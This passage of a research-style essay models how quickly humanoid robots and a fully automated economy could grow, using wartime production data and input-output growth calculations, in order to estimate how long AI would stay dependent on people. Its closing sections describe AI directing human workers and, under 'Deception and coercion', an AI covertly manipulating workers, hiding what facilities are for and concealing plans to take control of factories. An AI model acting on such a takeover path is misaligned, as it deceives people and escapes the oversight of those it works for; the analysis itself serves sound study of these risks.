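Denain and Rivière compared yearly growth in output before and after several emergencies to see how much a sudden rise in demand could speed up production. In this table, 2.8 means that output grew to 2.8 times its previous level in a year.

| Product | Before | After | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 times |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 times |
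| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 times |
| Small drones steered by video, Ukraine war | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, Ukraine war | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 times |

The estimated speed-up is 1.4 to 2.2 times, based on the most comparable cases. Output of four-legged robots, for example, now multiplies by about 2.3 a year. With that speed-up, it would multiply by 3.2 to 5 a year, doubling every five to eight months.

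These cases may overstate or understate how fast robots could be made. Governments at war could order car factories to make tanks, which would be much harder in peacetime. But a robot that could replace most manual workers would be worth far more to its makers than any product in the table. Even with wartime urgency and government money, the United States took four years to build its synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing.

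#### Factories and gears

Building new factories would cause the first delay. Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production of cars in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think six to nine months is realistic in China if money is not a constraint. In most Western countries a new plant takes two years or more, although companies could convert an existing car plant in six to ten months.

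Most parts would not slow production. Manufacturers already make billions of cameras and tens of billions of bearings a year, far more than robots would need. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, compact sets of gears that sit between a motor and a joint. Electric motors spin fast but with little turning force. A reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 slows a motor from 3,000 revolutions a minute to 30 and multiplies its turning force almost a hundredfold, so a small motor can lift a heavy leg. The gears must fit closely, because the length of the limb magnifies any looseness. If a shoulder joint has a tenth of a degree of play, a hand 70 centimetres away can move by more than a millimetre.

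A humanoid typically has 20 to 40 reducers. The design in the study uses six planetary reducers, four cycloidal reducers, and some of other types. The world makes about 3 million planetary and 2 million cycloidal reducers a year. Even if nobody else bought any, that would be enough of each type for only about 500,000 humanoids a year, or about thirty times the number made in 2025.

That limit depends on what kind of hands robots need. The study's design has fairly simple hands, while those of Tesla's current Optimus robot have about fifty motorised joints each. Denain and Rivière say that if most makers adopted hands this complex, each robot could need at least three times as many reducers. If every robot did, the limit would fall below 170,000. So if Brooks is right that robots need much better hands, they would also be harder to build in large numbers. Still, reducers are far easier to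 make than chips. They do not require clean rooms, and Chinese suppliers are expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière expect output to at least quadruple by 2030, and think it could grow ten- to thirtyfold if demand surged.

#### The range for 2030

In Denain and Rivière's main scenario, demand surges at the end of 2027, when manufacturers are making about 200,000 humanoids a year. Past surges alone would suggest 10 to 30 million a year by the end of 2030. After allowing for factories and reducers, they consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck.

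Forecasts that do not assume such an advance are lower. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) projects shipments of over 510,000 in 2030. Morgan Stanley expects 446,000 in China alone, not counting robots that companies build for their own use, according to a report carried by the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026).

If production reached 5 to 10 million a year, and most of the growth came after 2028, the world would have roughly 4 to 6 million humanoids by the end of 2030. A robot that worked 12 hours a day, every day, would put in about twice the hours of a full-time employee, so these robots might supply as many hours as 8 to 12 million people. Cotra guesses that AI currently depends on tens of millions of people. The robots would replace 8 to 12 million workers only if they were as fast and skilled as those workers, and many of them would be doing work unrelated to AI.

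All these estimates assume that human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion. Denain and Rivière calculate that making 10 million humanoids a year would take about twenty factories the size of Tesla's in Texas, with 40,000 people to build them and another 40,000 to 120,000 to operate them, not counting the people who make the parts. They also leave out robots helping to build more robots, which they expect would shorten their timelines after the first few waves of production. Their estimate is therefore of how quickly people could equip AI with bodies, which would require human cooperation for several years.

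### The factory in Liuzhou

In September 2026, UBTECH opened a factory in Liuzhou, in southern China, where it says robots build robots. The plant is designed to make over 10,000 humanoids a year and finish one every ten minutes. MixNews points out that each robot takes much longer than ten minutes to build, but the line works on several at once. At one every ten minutes, the plant could reach its yearly target in about 1,700 hours, which is roughly one daytime shift a day for most of the year.

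UBTECH's own wheeled robots unload, sort and carry parts. According to Sözcü's *İnsansı robotlar kendi fabrikalarını kurdu*, human workers and specialised equipment, including robot arms and rotating stations, still do much of the precision assembly. Company officials quoted in Khaama Press's *China Opens Smart Factory Where Humanoid Robots Build Other Robots* say robots with cameras and touch sensors also pick up and install small components. UBTECH has not disclosed what share of the work the robots do without help.

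Demand may limit the factory's output before its workforce does. Khaama Press reports that analysts doubt the market can absorb 10,000 humanoids a year from the plant in the near term, because most industrial customers are still running trials. UBTECH's 2026 target for its industrial Walker S series is 5,000 robots.

Even if robots did every job in the factory, it would still be far from reproducing itself, because the motors, gears, bearings, batteries, sensors and electronics it uses come from China's wider manufacturing network. The laboratory machines that assembled copies of themselves similarly relied on finished modules.

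## Economic models of an economy that builds its own workers

A factory that makes robots needs steel, motors, chips and electricity, so robots can multiply only as fast as the industries that supply these things. Governments keep detailed records of what industries buy from each other, and researchers can use them to estimate how quickly a whole industrial economy could reproduce itself if machines did all the work. They usually estimate about a year, while most rich economies today take several decades to double in size.

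### What industries buy from each other

An input-output table shows how much each industry buys from every other industry. For example, one entry shows the value of the aluminium that goes into a dollar's worth of aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950. According to Binder, he was right to within a couple of percentage points. The US government still surveys businesses for these tables every five years, and publishes separate tables of the buildings and equipment that each industry owns.

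A small example shows how such tables can give a growth rate. A hypothetical economy has two industries, one that makes materials and one that makes machinery, including the robots that do all the work. Making a dollar's worth of materials uses up 20 cents' worth of other materials, and making a dollar's worth of machinery uses up 40 cents' worth of materials. For each dollar of annual output, the materials industry needs two dollars' worth of machinery in its plants, and the machinery industry needs one dollar's worth. A tenth of all machinery wears out each year.

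| Millions of dollars | Materials industry | Machinery industry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly output | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| Materials used up each year | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Machinery in place | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Machinery that wears out each year | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The two industries use all $50 million of materials. Of the $100 million of new machinery, $20 million replaces worn-out machinery. The other $80 million adds to a stock of $200 million, so the economy grows by 40 percent a year. If new machinery starts work as soon as it is finished, the economy doubles in about 21 months.

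### The von Neumann growth rate

John von Neumann, who also designed the self-copying machine on a grid, worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. This rate assumes that the economy reinvests everything it produces beyond its running costs. It satisfies the equation

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

where *x* is a list of every industry's yearly output and *g* is the growth rate. *A* gives the goods each industry uses up per dollar of output, *D* the equipment it must replace each year, and *B* the equipment it must have in place. The equation states that output is just enough to cover running costs, repairs and expansion. For machinery in the example, it becomes 100 = 0 + 20 + 200*g*, which gives *g* = 0.4.

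With hundreds of industries, a computer has to solve for the growth rate *g* and the mix of industries *x* together. Only one growth rate comes with a mix in which no industry's output is negative. Growth compounds because new equipment is immediately used to make more equipment, so the economy doubles in a time of about 0.69 divided by *g*.

AI would not need rapid growth to stop depending on people, because a network of machines that makes everything it needs can survive indefinitely without growing. In the example, the economy would stop growing only if machinery wore out at 50 percent a year, five times the assumed rate.

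### Binder's calculation

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), a series of posts on how fast an automated economy could grow, applies this method to 398 American industries. It uses tables from 2017 and keeps that year's production methods, except that machines replace the workers. Binder adds two industries to the tables, one that builds robots and one that runs data centres.

He assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and works around the clock, which lets it replace about four full-time workers who each cost $70,000 a year. The robots' AI runs in data centres, where a server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling and power supply. Each server provides enough computing for about 130 workers. He bases the figure of 130 on researcher Joseph Carlsmith's estimate of how much computing would match a human brain.

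The result depends on how intensively factories use their equipment. Many now run only one or two shifts a day, and robots could keep them running all night.

| Use of equipment | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Growth rate if replacing labour costs ten times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.56 | 15 months | 0.33 |
| Full capacity within existing shifts | 0.72 | 12 months | 0.42 |
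| Round the clock, with pauses for maintenance | 0.79 | 11 months | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week, without pauses | 1.26 | 7 months | 0.69 |

In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing makes up only 1.4 percent of output and data centres 0.5 percent. Construction and machinery make up 37 percent, compared with 6 percent of the American economy now. Even if the workers were free, growth would rise only from 0.56 to 0.61 with today's use of equipment, because the economy would still have to build the factories.

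In a later essay, Binder writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly, but his own table shows that, with round-the-clock use, the annual growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.46 and the doubling time would rise from 11 months to 18. That is still very fast, but a tenfold increase does not cover all the uncertainty, because Carlsmith's plausible range for the computing needed to match the brain spans a factor of 10,000. If AI needed a hundred times as much computing as Binder assumes, a $425,000 server would replace only 1.3 workers. Binder points out that the cost of running AI at a given level of ability has been falling rapidly, so this problem might not last long.

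Using coarser tables and assuming free labour, he finds similar growth rates for other rich countries, from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, with the United States at 0.54. He excludes his rates for Britain and Ireland because of problems with the data. The similarity is reassuring but hardly surprising, since these countries use much the same machines and buy many of them from each other.

His treatment of wear seems reasonable too. In the tables, a machine is assumed to lose value at the same yearly rate however hard it works. If wear rose in proportion to use, growth with round-the-clock operation would fall by about 2.5 percentage points. But some of the recorded loss of value comes from machines becoming obsolete, which would not happen in a model without new technology.

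### Construction delays, depletion and consumption

Factories take time to build, and this delay slows growth more when an economy grows quickly. Suppose an economy would grow at a rate *a* if new capacity were ready at once, but new capacity takes *L* years to build. Each year's new capacity then comes from the smaller output of *L* years earlier, so the growth rate satisfies *g* = *ae*^(−*gL*). With *a* = 0.8 and a delay of one year, growth is 0.49. Doubling *a* to 1.6 raises growth only to 0.75, because in a faster-growing economy, the previous year's output is a smaller fraction of current output.

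In Binder's full model, average delays of six months for buildings and five weeks for equipment reduce growth from 0.79 to 0.66. An average delay of two years for buildings reduces it to 0.48. He estimates that the average delay is about half the construction time, because many materials arrive near the end, so a six-month delay means construction takes a year. That is fast for a chip factory, although he expects robot crews to work faster than human ones.

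Metal depletion has little effect. Iron, which matters most, is abundant. Copper is more of a problem because its ores have been getting poorer for more than a century. Binder estimates that copper mines would need about twice as much equipment per ton if the economy were five times its present size. But mining is a small part of the economy, so he expects poorer ores of all kinds to reduce growth by only about 0.02. Manufacturers could also replace much of the copper with aluminium.

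Oil would run short much sooner. Binder estimates that about 1,500 billion barrels remain recoverable and that doubling the economy would take 700 to 1,000 billion of them. An economy five times as large would need more oil than exists. If the economy switched entirely to nuclear electricity, growth with round-the-clock use would be about 0.50 at the costs expected for 2030. With solar panels and four hours of battery storage, it would be 0.45. Four hours of storage would not power a factory through the night, so a network that relied on solar power alone would grow more slowly than this or shut down part of its industry after dark.

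The combined effect of these allowances looks like this:

| Allowances included | Growth with today's use of equipment | Growth with round-the-clock use |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much equipment | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.59 |
| Part of output goes to consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 |

The last row gives doubling times of roughly three years and two years. A complete switch to solar or nuclear power would reduce growth more than the energy problem assumed in the table. The allowance for consumption is also uncertain, since it depends on what the owners of the machines want. Competing countries or companies might reinvest almost everything, while people who felt secure might prefer to enjoy their new wealth. An AI population without people would have no household consumption.

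Some of Binder's assumptions make growth slower than it might be. The factories of 2017 had offices, canteens and driver's cabs, which robots would not need. A later part of the series removes these, improves the management of ordinary plants, uses cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and considers older production methods. The fastest growth rate that American production methods would allow has fallen by more than half since 1947, because companies saved labour by using more machinery for each ton of steel or aluminium. Some of the old methods become attractive again when robots are cheap. With all these changes, the central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. This range is much less certain than the original calculation, because nobody has tried using robots to run plants with 1947 methods.

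### Changing what the economy makes

All these growth rates apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The present economy makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. In the two-industry example, if 160 million of the same 200 million dollars' worth of machinery were in materials plants and 40 million in machinery plants, the economy would make only 40 million dollars' worth of machinery a year. Half of this would replace worn-out equipment, so growth would start at 10 percent instead of 40.

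The quickest way to correct the imbalance is to put all new machinery into making more machinery. The machinery industry then grows very fast while the materials plants slowly wear out, and after about 17 months the two are back in balance. The economy then grows by 40 percent a year, but stays about seven months behind where it would have been with the right mix from the start.

Binder models the same process for the American economy with 71 broader industries. A planner decides which industries to expand without reducing what people can consume. In the model, machinery and metal production double within months because they start from a low level. Energy grows slowest among the important industries because power stations need a lot of equipment and the economy already uses most of what they produce. Binder therefore treats the output of utilities, mainly electricity, as the best single measure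 of progress.

| Years until energy output reaches | Twice today's level | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's use of equipment, free labour | 4.1 | 5.8 | 7.2 |
| Today's use of equipment, with the cost of robots and computing | 4.3 | 6.2 | 7.7 |
| Round-the-clock use, with the cost of robots and computing | 2.4 | 3.8 | 4.9 |

These figures leave out construction delays. With plausible delays and saving rates, the first doubling takes about four to five years. For example, if the economy reinvests half its output and new equipment takes six months to enter use, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. With less saving and a delay of one year, the first doubling takes nearly seven years. Converting old buildings and scrapping old machines speeds this up by a few months at most, because the economy is still using most of them and some, such as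 houses, are of little use in making steel.

The model's robot population passes 20 million in about four years, which roughly matches Epoch AI's separate study of robot production. But the model assumes a planner who knows every industry's needs in advance, which is optimistic because thousands of companies and investors would actually make these decisions. Real companies would build some of the wrong factories and wait to see whether others built the right ones. On the other hand, they might have started building before AI could do all the work, in which case the economy would already be closer to the fastest-growing mix.

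### Starting from a small seed

The series also includes a much simpler model, in which investors build a separate automated economy alongside the existing one. Let *Y* be the yearly output of the existing economy, which stays constant, and *i* the share of it that goes into the automated part each year. The automated part has capital *K*, meaning its factories, robots and other equipment. It reinvests all its own net output and so grows at the rate *g*, in addition to what it receives from outside:

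d*K*/d*t* = *gK* + *iY*

If it starts from nothing, its capital after *t* years is

*K* = (*iY*/*g*)(*e*^(*gt*) − 1)

Suppose that each dollar of yearly output requires *k* dollars of capital. The automated part then matches the existing economy when its capital reaches *kY*. Setting *K* equal to *kY* and solving for *t* gives the time until total output has doubled:

*t* = (1/*g*) ln(1 + *gk*/*i*)

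For example, if the growth rate is 0.6, capital is worth three years of output, and investment is 1 percent of output, then *gk*/*i* is 180. The natural logarithm of 181 is about 5.2, so total output doubles in 8.7 years. The next table varies the growth rate and the investment.

| Share of output invested | Time to double if *g* = 0.6 | Time to double if *g* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4.5 years | 6.9 years |
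| 1% | 8.7 years | 15.0 years |
| 0.1% | 12.5 years | 22.7 years |

The middle column agrees well with the series, which gives about five years for an investment of 13 percent and about twelve for 0.1 percent. Thirteen percent is roughly the share of American output that now goes into physical capital, including housing, and is meant as an upper limit.

The amount invested has surprisingly little effect on how long the automated part of the economy takes to catch up. Cutting investment from 13 percent to 0.1 percent, a 130-fold reduction, makes catching up take only about three times as long. A small country or a very large company could therefore start the process, and opposition that reduced investment would delay it but not stop it. The growth rate matters more, so slow construction or expensive computing is a bigger obstacle than a lack of investment.

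The formula is less reliable for small seeds because it applies the full growth rate from the first dollar, as if a few million dollars could buy a tiny copy of the entire industrial network. But a modern chip foundry costs about 10 billion dollars by Ellery's estimate, and nobody can build one at a thousandth of the scale. A small automated economy would have to buy its chips from the human economy until it was large enough to support its own chip industry.

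### Forethought's two estimates

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note from Forethought, which studies the effects of advanced AI, reaches a similar answer with less data. It uses two methods, which it describes as rough, to estimate how quickly robots and factories could double.

Its preferred method compares what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints both figures in billions, which does not affect the ratio.) If all of that value were new factories and machines, manufacturing would replace its own capital in about two years. Forethought then adjusts this estimate to get a doubling time of about a year or less. Paying for labour would slow growth, but factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might make them two to four times as productive.

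This comparison leaves out much of the supply chain. Value added excludes the electricity, ore and other goods that factories buy, so the 5.4 trillion dollars does not include the power stations and mines that provide them, which would also have to double. Binder's tables include them, and energy is the slowest part of his transition.

The other method is to estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours at twice the usual speed would produce $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But a robot's price includes only a small part of its factory's cost, because the factory will make robots for many years. If the robot population doubled every year, the robots would have to earn back the cost of new factories much sooner.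 Forethought lengthens the doubling time to one or two years to account for this and for the cost of building quickly, then shortens it to about a year or less because AI would replace expensive engineers and managers.

A robot would produce $240,000 worth of work only while workers were scarce. As robots became common, the price of their work would fall, even though each could still weld just as many joints. Binder's method handles this better because it follows the goods each industry needs instead of measuring output by wages. Forethought also gives less weight to the robot calculation.

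The estimates do not independently confirm each other. Forethought thanks Binder and his colleague Constantin Arnscheidt for suggesting the comparison of factory output with capital, and Arnscheidt also did early work on Binder's project. Elsewhere, Forethought's note puts the likely initial doubling time at "on the order of a few years", which is less definite than the one year in its table.

Forethought expects growth to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. In many industries, costs fall by half after production has doubled between one and five times, and if robots cost half as much to make, their number can grow twice as fast. Suppose the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles with every three doublings. Any number of doublings would then take less than five years in total. In practice the doublings would stop when something ran out, and Forethought uses the reproduction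 rates of living things to estimate an upper limit on the speed of growth. This acceleration depends on costs continuing to fall as they have in other industries, while Binder's main calculation assumes no improvement.

### Assuming that the robots work

All these models assume that the hardest engineering is already done, so that AI systems can do any job and robots can carry out their instructions. Binder acknowledges that current robots may lack dexterity and intelligence, but thinks advanced AI would make these problems straightforward to solve. If Brooks is right about how hard robotic hands are to develop, growth might start ten or more years later but proceed at the same rate.

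The same assumption explains most of the disagreement with economists who expect AI to add only a few percentage points to growth. Binder argues that they are implicitly predicting that full automation will not happen. He accepts that they may be right, but considers their prediction a claim about technology rather than economics. A reader who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, similarly thought that he had shown an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was.

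Input-output tables also leave out tacit knowledge. They record how much a chip factory spends on gases and machinery, but not what its engineers know about keeping the machines adjusted. In the model, a new factory works as well as the old ones once it has the right equipment. TSMC's experience in Arizona suggests that this is true only if somebody also brings the knowledge.

Binder gives little weight to the time companies would need to adopt the technology. He argues that a few years matter little when nobody knows whether AI that can replace people will arrive in 2030 or 2050. This is fair for predicting when the explosion will happen. But the period of dependence starts only when AI matches people at cognitive work, so a few years of slow adoption could make up a large part of it.

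He also expects regulation to cause delays. A country that banned the robots would fall behind its neighbours, and an international ban would have to hold everywhere, despite the profits available to anyone who broke it. The input-output tables are not evidence for or against this argument, which is about incentives. Governments have sometimes restricted profitable technologies for decades, though few of those technologies would have made a country many times richer.

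### Diminishing returns

Economists normally expect each extra machine to add less output than the last. A common formula for output is *K*^(1/3)*L*^(2/3), where *K* is capital and *L* is labour. If the number of workers stays the same, doubling the machines raises output by only 26 percent, because there are not enough people to operate them. Growth from investment alone therefore slows down. Robots that do people's work would change this, because capital and labour could double together, which would double output.

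Critics object that explosive growth requires capital to keep reproducing itself without any loss of efficiency. Land, good sites for power stations and rich ores cannot double. If the same kind of formula applies, the slowdown depends on these scarce inputs' share of production costs. With a 5 percent share, growth is about 11 percent slower once capital has increased tenfold, and 29 percent slower after a thousandfold increase. With a 30 percent share, the growth rate halves after the first tenfold increase.

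Diminishing returns would therefore slow the growth of a very large economy a good deal, but they seem unlikely to prevent the first few doublings. Binder already allows for the most obvious cases, oil and metals. But the formula assumes that machines can partly make up for whatever is scarce. If they cannot do so for some input, growth could stop altogether.

Growth in these calculations would not slow either if new scientific ideas became harder to find, because Binder's economy can grow by building more of the same factories. AI would eventually need new science to survive indefinitely, as Cotra's definition requires, but the economy could double a few times without it.

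### Chips inside broad industries

Even in a table of 398 industries, American statistics put advanced AI processors in the same industry as simple components that cost a few cents. If that industry's output doubles in the model, the increase could be in either product. The equipment figures are even coarser, with only about 70 groups. Binder gives each detailed industry its group's average, so chip factories appear to need as much equipment per dollar of output as the electronics industry in general. This probably makes advanced chip factories look too easy to expand, because they are among the most expensive factories in the world.

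Time may be a greater difficulty than cost. Suppose a chip plant takes three years to build and bring into full production, while the economy grows at a rate of 0.59 a year. By the time the plant opens, the economy will be about six times as large. Chip-makers would have to start several times as many plants as they currently needed, and the few companies that supply their machines would have to expand even earlier. Binder told readers who raised this problem that he doubts chips would be the bottleneck, because they make up a small share of the equipment and companies could compensate for long delays by building more plants. He also acknowledged that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger industry, as he had not studied it in detail.

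His own estimate of computing needs is a better defence. Nvidia had shipped about 7 million of its recent GPUs by October 2025, enough for 875,000 servers. If each server could do the thinking of 130 workers, together they could do the thinking of about 114 million. An automated economy could then grow for several years before it ran out of chips, even if chip production expanded slowly. But if AI needed a hundred times as much computing, the same chips would replace only about 1.1 million workers, and chip production would seriously constrain growth almost at once.

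### Goods from abroad

Binder calculates the fastest growth rate for a closed economy, which neither imports nor exports, but the United States buys its most advanced lithography machines from the Netherlands and most of its advanced chips from Taiwan. Binder treats such goods as if American factories made them by the same methods as other products in their industry, and therefore assumes parts closure instead of demonstrating it.

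His transition model holds existing trade at its present level and requires all additional production to come from within the country. Under this assumption, an automated American economy could not order more machines from the Netherlands as it grew. If it depended on those machines and their supply could not expand, its growth would become linear, like that of a lunar factory with a fixed allowance of imported parts.

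This is a serious objection to the idea that one country could do it alone, at least at the speed Binder calculates. The objection is much weaker for the whole world, which imports nothing. The similar growth rates for rich countries suggest that a world economy using their methods could also grow quickly, but the tables do not show how small a part of that economy could manage without the rest.

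### The last few tasks

The models might also fail because machines never learn some essential task. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti call such tasks "weak links". If a production process still needs a person for one of them, improving the rest brings little benefit, and they expect this to keep growth fairly slow for decades. Their model assumes that machines take over tasks gradually, whereas Binder starts with an economy in which machines can do everything.

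Binder replies that a small remaining share of human work would leave plenty of room for growth. If 100 workers are spread evenly over twenty tasks and machines take over nineteen, all 100 can do the last task, which only five did before. Production can then grow twentyfold before it needs more people. If the economy doubled every year, it would reach this limit after a little more than four years, and Binder expects machines would probably have learned the remaining tasks by then.

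The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that anyone can do the remaining work. The last tasks might include repairing lithography machines, which takes years to learn. If only a tenth of the 95 freed workers could do this work, it would have 14.5 workers instead of 100, and production could grow only about threefold. AI could ease the shortage by training people or guiding them through the work, and companies could attract workers with very high wages.

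Binder's reply is also about growth, not independence. An economy that had grown twentyfold in this way would employ every available worker on the one task machines could not do. If that task were essential, production would stop without people, so the economy would not have reached even adequacy on Cotra's scale.

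## How AI could use people and existing industry to become independent

A self-copying factory on the Moon would have to build up its industry from a small set of machines. On Earth, AI could instead take over people's jobs one at a time in an economy that already reproduces itself.

Starting with human help and existing industry would be much easier for AI than building everything from scratch. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the fixed assets of the American economy, such as buildings and machinery, at roughly $50 trillion. In such an economy, a robot that can do only half a job is still useful because a person can do the other half, whereas on the Moon nobody would be there to finish it. Forethought expects robots to multiply faster in practice than in its thought experiment, in which they build every factory from scratch, because people would help and companies would convert existing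 plants.

The drawback of relying on people is that nobody finds out how much AI still needs them until they stop helping. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests that we will not easily notice when AI systems first become able to do AI research alone, because no company would hand over the work while the systems could barely do it. The same is probably true of running a chip factory.

### Automation for profit

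AI could become independent without any AI system intending it, because companies wanted to save money. The technology commentator Daniel Miessler told Fortune (2026) that he believes companies would rather use machines for all their work than pay people. He sees AI as continuing what the Industrial Revolution began.

At first, companies would probably need more people. *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, a series from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes a US government plan that calls for investment in electricians and cooling technicians to build and maintain AI infrastructure. Binder expects investors in an automation boom to outbid other buyers for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods and bring idle factories back into use. He thinks factories might employ more people during the boom. The number of people working for AI could therefore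 rise for several years even as robots took over more tasks.

Companies might also lose money on AI before they made any. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used US Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021 and found that manufacturers became less productive when they first adopted AI. Unfinished goods piled up, and the firms bought robots and shed workers. Early adopters that survived the initial losses later grew faster. The AI of those years was far less capable than the systems Cotra and Binder have in mind, but factories would still have to reorganise around more capable AI.

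It is less clear that the profit motive would replace the last human workers. Suppose a technician costs $70,000 a year and divides the time equally among a hundred tasks. Automating one task saves $700 a year, so a $20,000 machine for that task would take almost twenty-nine years to pay for itself. But once machines do the other ninety-nine tasks, the company is paying $70,000 a year for the last one, and the same machine would pay for itself in under four months.

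This reasoning applies only if the technician has to be there all year. If the last task comes up once a year and a visiting contractor does it for $500, the company saves almost nothing by automating it. Rare jobs, such as relining a furnace or rewinding a large transformer, might therefore stay with people the longest, even though production would eventually stop if nobody did them. General-purpose robots would weaken this effect, since a company wouldn't need to buy a separate machine for each rare job.

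### Paying people to do the work

AI systems with money could hire people. Construction firms and machine shops routinely work for customers they never meet, and a human-run company could sign contracts on an AI system's behalf. At $70,000 each, 5,000 workers would cost $350 million a year, and a million would cost $70 billion. An AI system that could do most office work might earn the $350 million fairly easily.

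*Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) gives a reason to think that recruiting workers would become easier. When automation removes the simple tasks from an occupation, the remaining work requires more expertise and usually pays better. When it removes the hardest tasks, more people can do what is left, and wages tend to fall. An AI system that diagnosed faults and left the manual repairs to a person would have this second effect. It could choose from a much larger pool of workers and replace anyone who refused to work. A few specialists could then no longer stop production by striking, though a strike by all the workers still would.

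Wages might rise anyway during an investment boom. Forethought thinks pay for physical work could go up, but is unsure because office workers who had lost their jobs would compete for that work.

### People under AI direction

Forethought describes AI-directed human labour as the first stage of an industrial explosion, before fully automated factories. This stage could begin quickly because it needs better AI but not better robots. An AI system would guide workers in real time and use recordings of their work to improve whole factories and coordinate large projects.

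Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold. It multiplies a factor of 2 for more productive workers by 3 for better-run organisations and 2 for a larger manual workforce, then rounds the result from 12 to 10.

The factor for individual workers is high. Forethought relies mainly on two studies of differences between workers. In the one that covers mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above average produces 1.2 times as much as the average worker, and a worker three standard deviations above produces 1.6 times as much. In the other study, a worker three standard deviations above average produces 1.9 times as much. If performance follows a bell curve, only about one worker in 740 reaches three standard deviations. An AI system would have to bring the average worker up to this level, although part of the difference presumably comes from strength,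 stamina and practice, which instructions cannot supply.

Companies that have guided workers with headsets report smaller gains. Boeing said smart glasses cut the time its technicians spent on aircraft wiring by about a quarter, so each could do about a third more. General Electric reported a similar improvement for a technician wiring a wind turbine. Both tasks suit step-by-step instructions, and both companies were describing their own projects. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond more carefully studied about 5,000 customer-support workers who received suggestions from an AI system. The workers resolved about 14 percent more problems an hour on average. Novices improved by about a third, while the most experienced workers hardly improved. This was office work with an early system, but the results fit the idea that AI advice mostly helps weaker workers catch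 up.

Forethought's factor of 3 for organisations comes from studies in which a firm two standard deviations above the average is 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive. *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses official American data and gets a much smaller figure. A plant at the 90th percentile produces roughly 50 percent more than the average plant from the same inputs. Only about a third of the spread in productivity comes from management, research, information technology and workers' education, which AI might replace. The rest reflects factors like location, pricing and measurement error. Closing that third of the gap would raise an average plant's output by around 15 percent. Because that third includes workers' education, multiplying the factor for organisations by the one for individual workers counts some of the same improvement twice.

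Forethought gives no source for doubling the manual workforce, but rich countries have enough people for it. In the United States, about a fifth of workers have jobs in production, construction, repair or transport, so that number would double if a quarter of other workers joined them. The new workers would also need machines. Some could work night shifts on existing equipment, but not at steelworks and chemical plants, which already run around the clock.

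One reader objected that Forethought had ignored Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process doesn't speed up the rest. If a worker's part of a job and a furnace's part each take an hour, doubling the worker's speed cuts the total from two hours to one and a half, so output rises by a third.

A common economic formula for output, *K*^(1/3)*L*^(2/3), roughly accounts for this. If twice as many people each work twice as fast, labour (*L*) quadruples, but with the same machines (*K*) output is only about 2.5 times as high. The table applies the formula to several sets of assumptions.

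| Assumptions | Speed of workers | Number of workers | Output with the same machines | Better-run firms | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, no shortage of machines | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 12 times |
| Forethought, same machines | 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 7.6 times |
| Low end of Forethought's evidence | 1.6 | 2 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 3.7 times |
| Gains closer to headset trials and American plant data | 1.2 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.15 | 2.1 times |

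The evidence fits a twofold to fourfold increase better than a tenfold one. The gain might be larger in poorer countries, where many firms are further behind the best, though an AI system's advice would not fix bad roads or an unreliable power supply. Even a doubling would help get robots and chip plants built sooner.

People working under an AI system's direction could also help make their own labour unnecessary. The cameras that let an AI system guide a repair would record how people do repairs, including things they have never written down. Robots could learn from these recordings, although Brooks would point out that they contain nothing about touch.

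### Deception and coercion

The manipulation or coercion that Cotra mentions in Planned Obsolescence could happen in secret, as it does in *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of an AI takeover.

An AI would have difficulty hiding a power station or a chip factory, but it may only need to hide what the facility is for. During the Second World War, the American atomic bomb project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women with little technical training ran the machines that separated uranium. They knew how to adjust the dials but not what the machines were for, and in a contest they produced more than the scientists who had developed the process. Their managers, however, did know the purpose.

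An AI system might not need to tell many lies. If companies wanted robot factories anyway, the workers who built them would correctly believe they were working for an ordinary customer. The AI system would only have to conceal that it meant to control the factories later.

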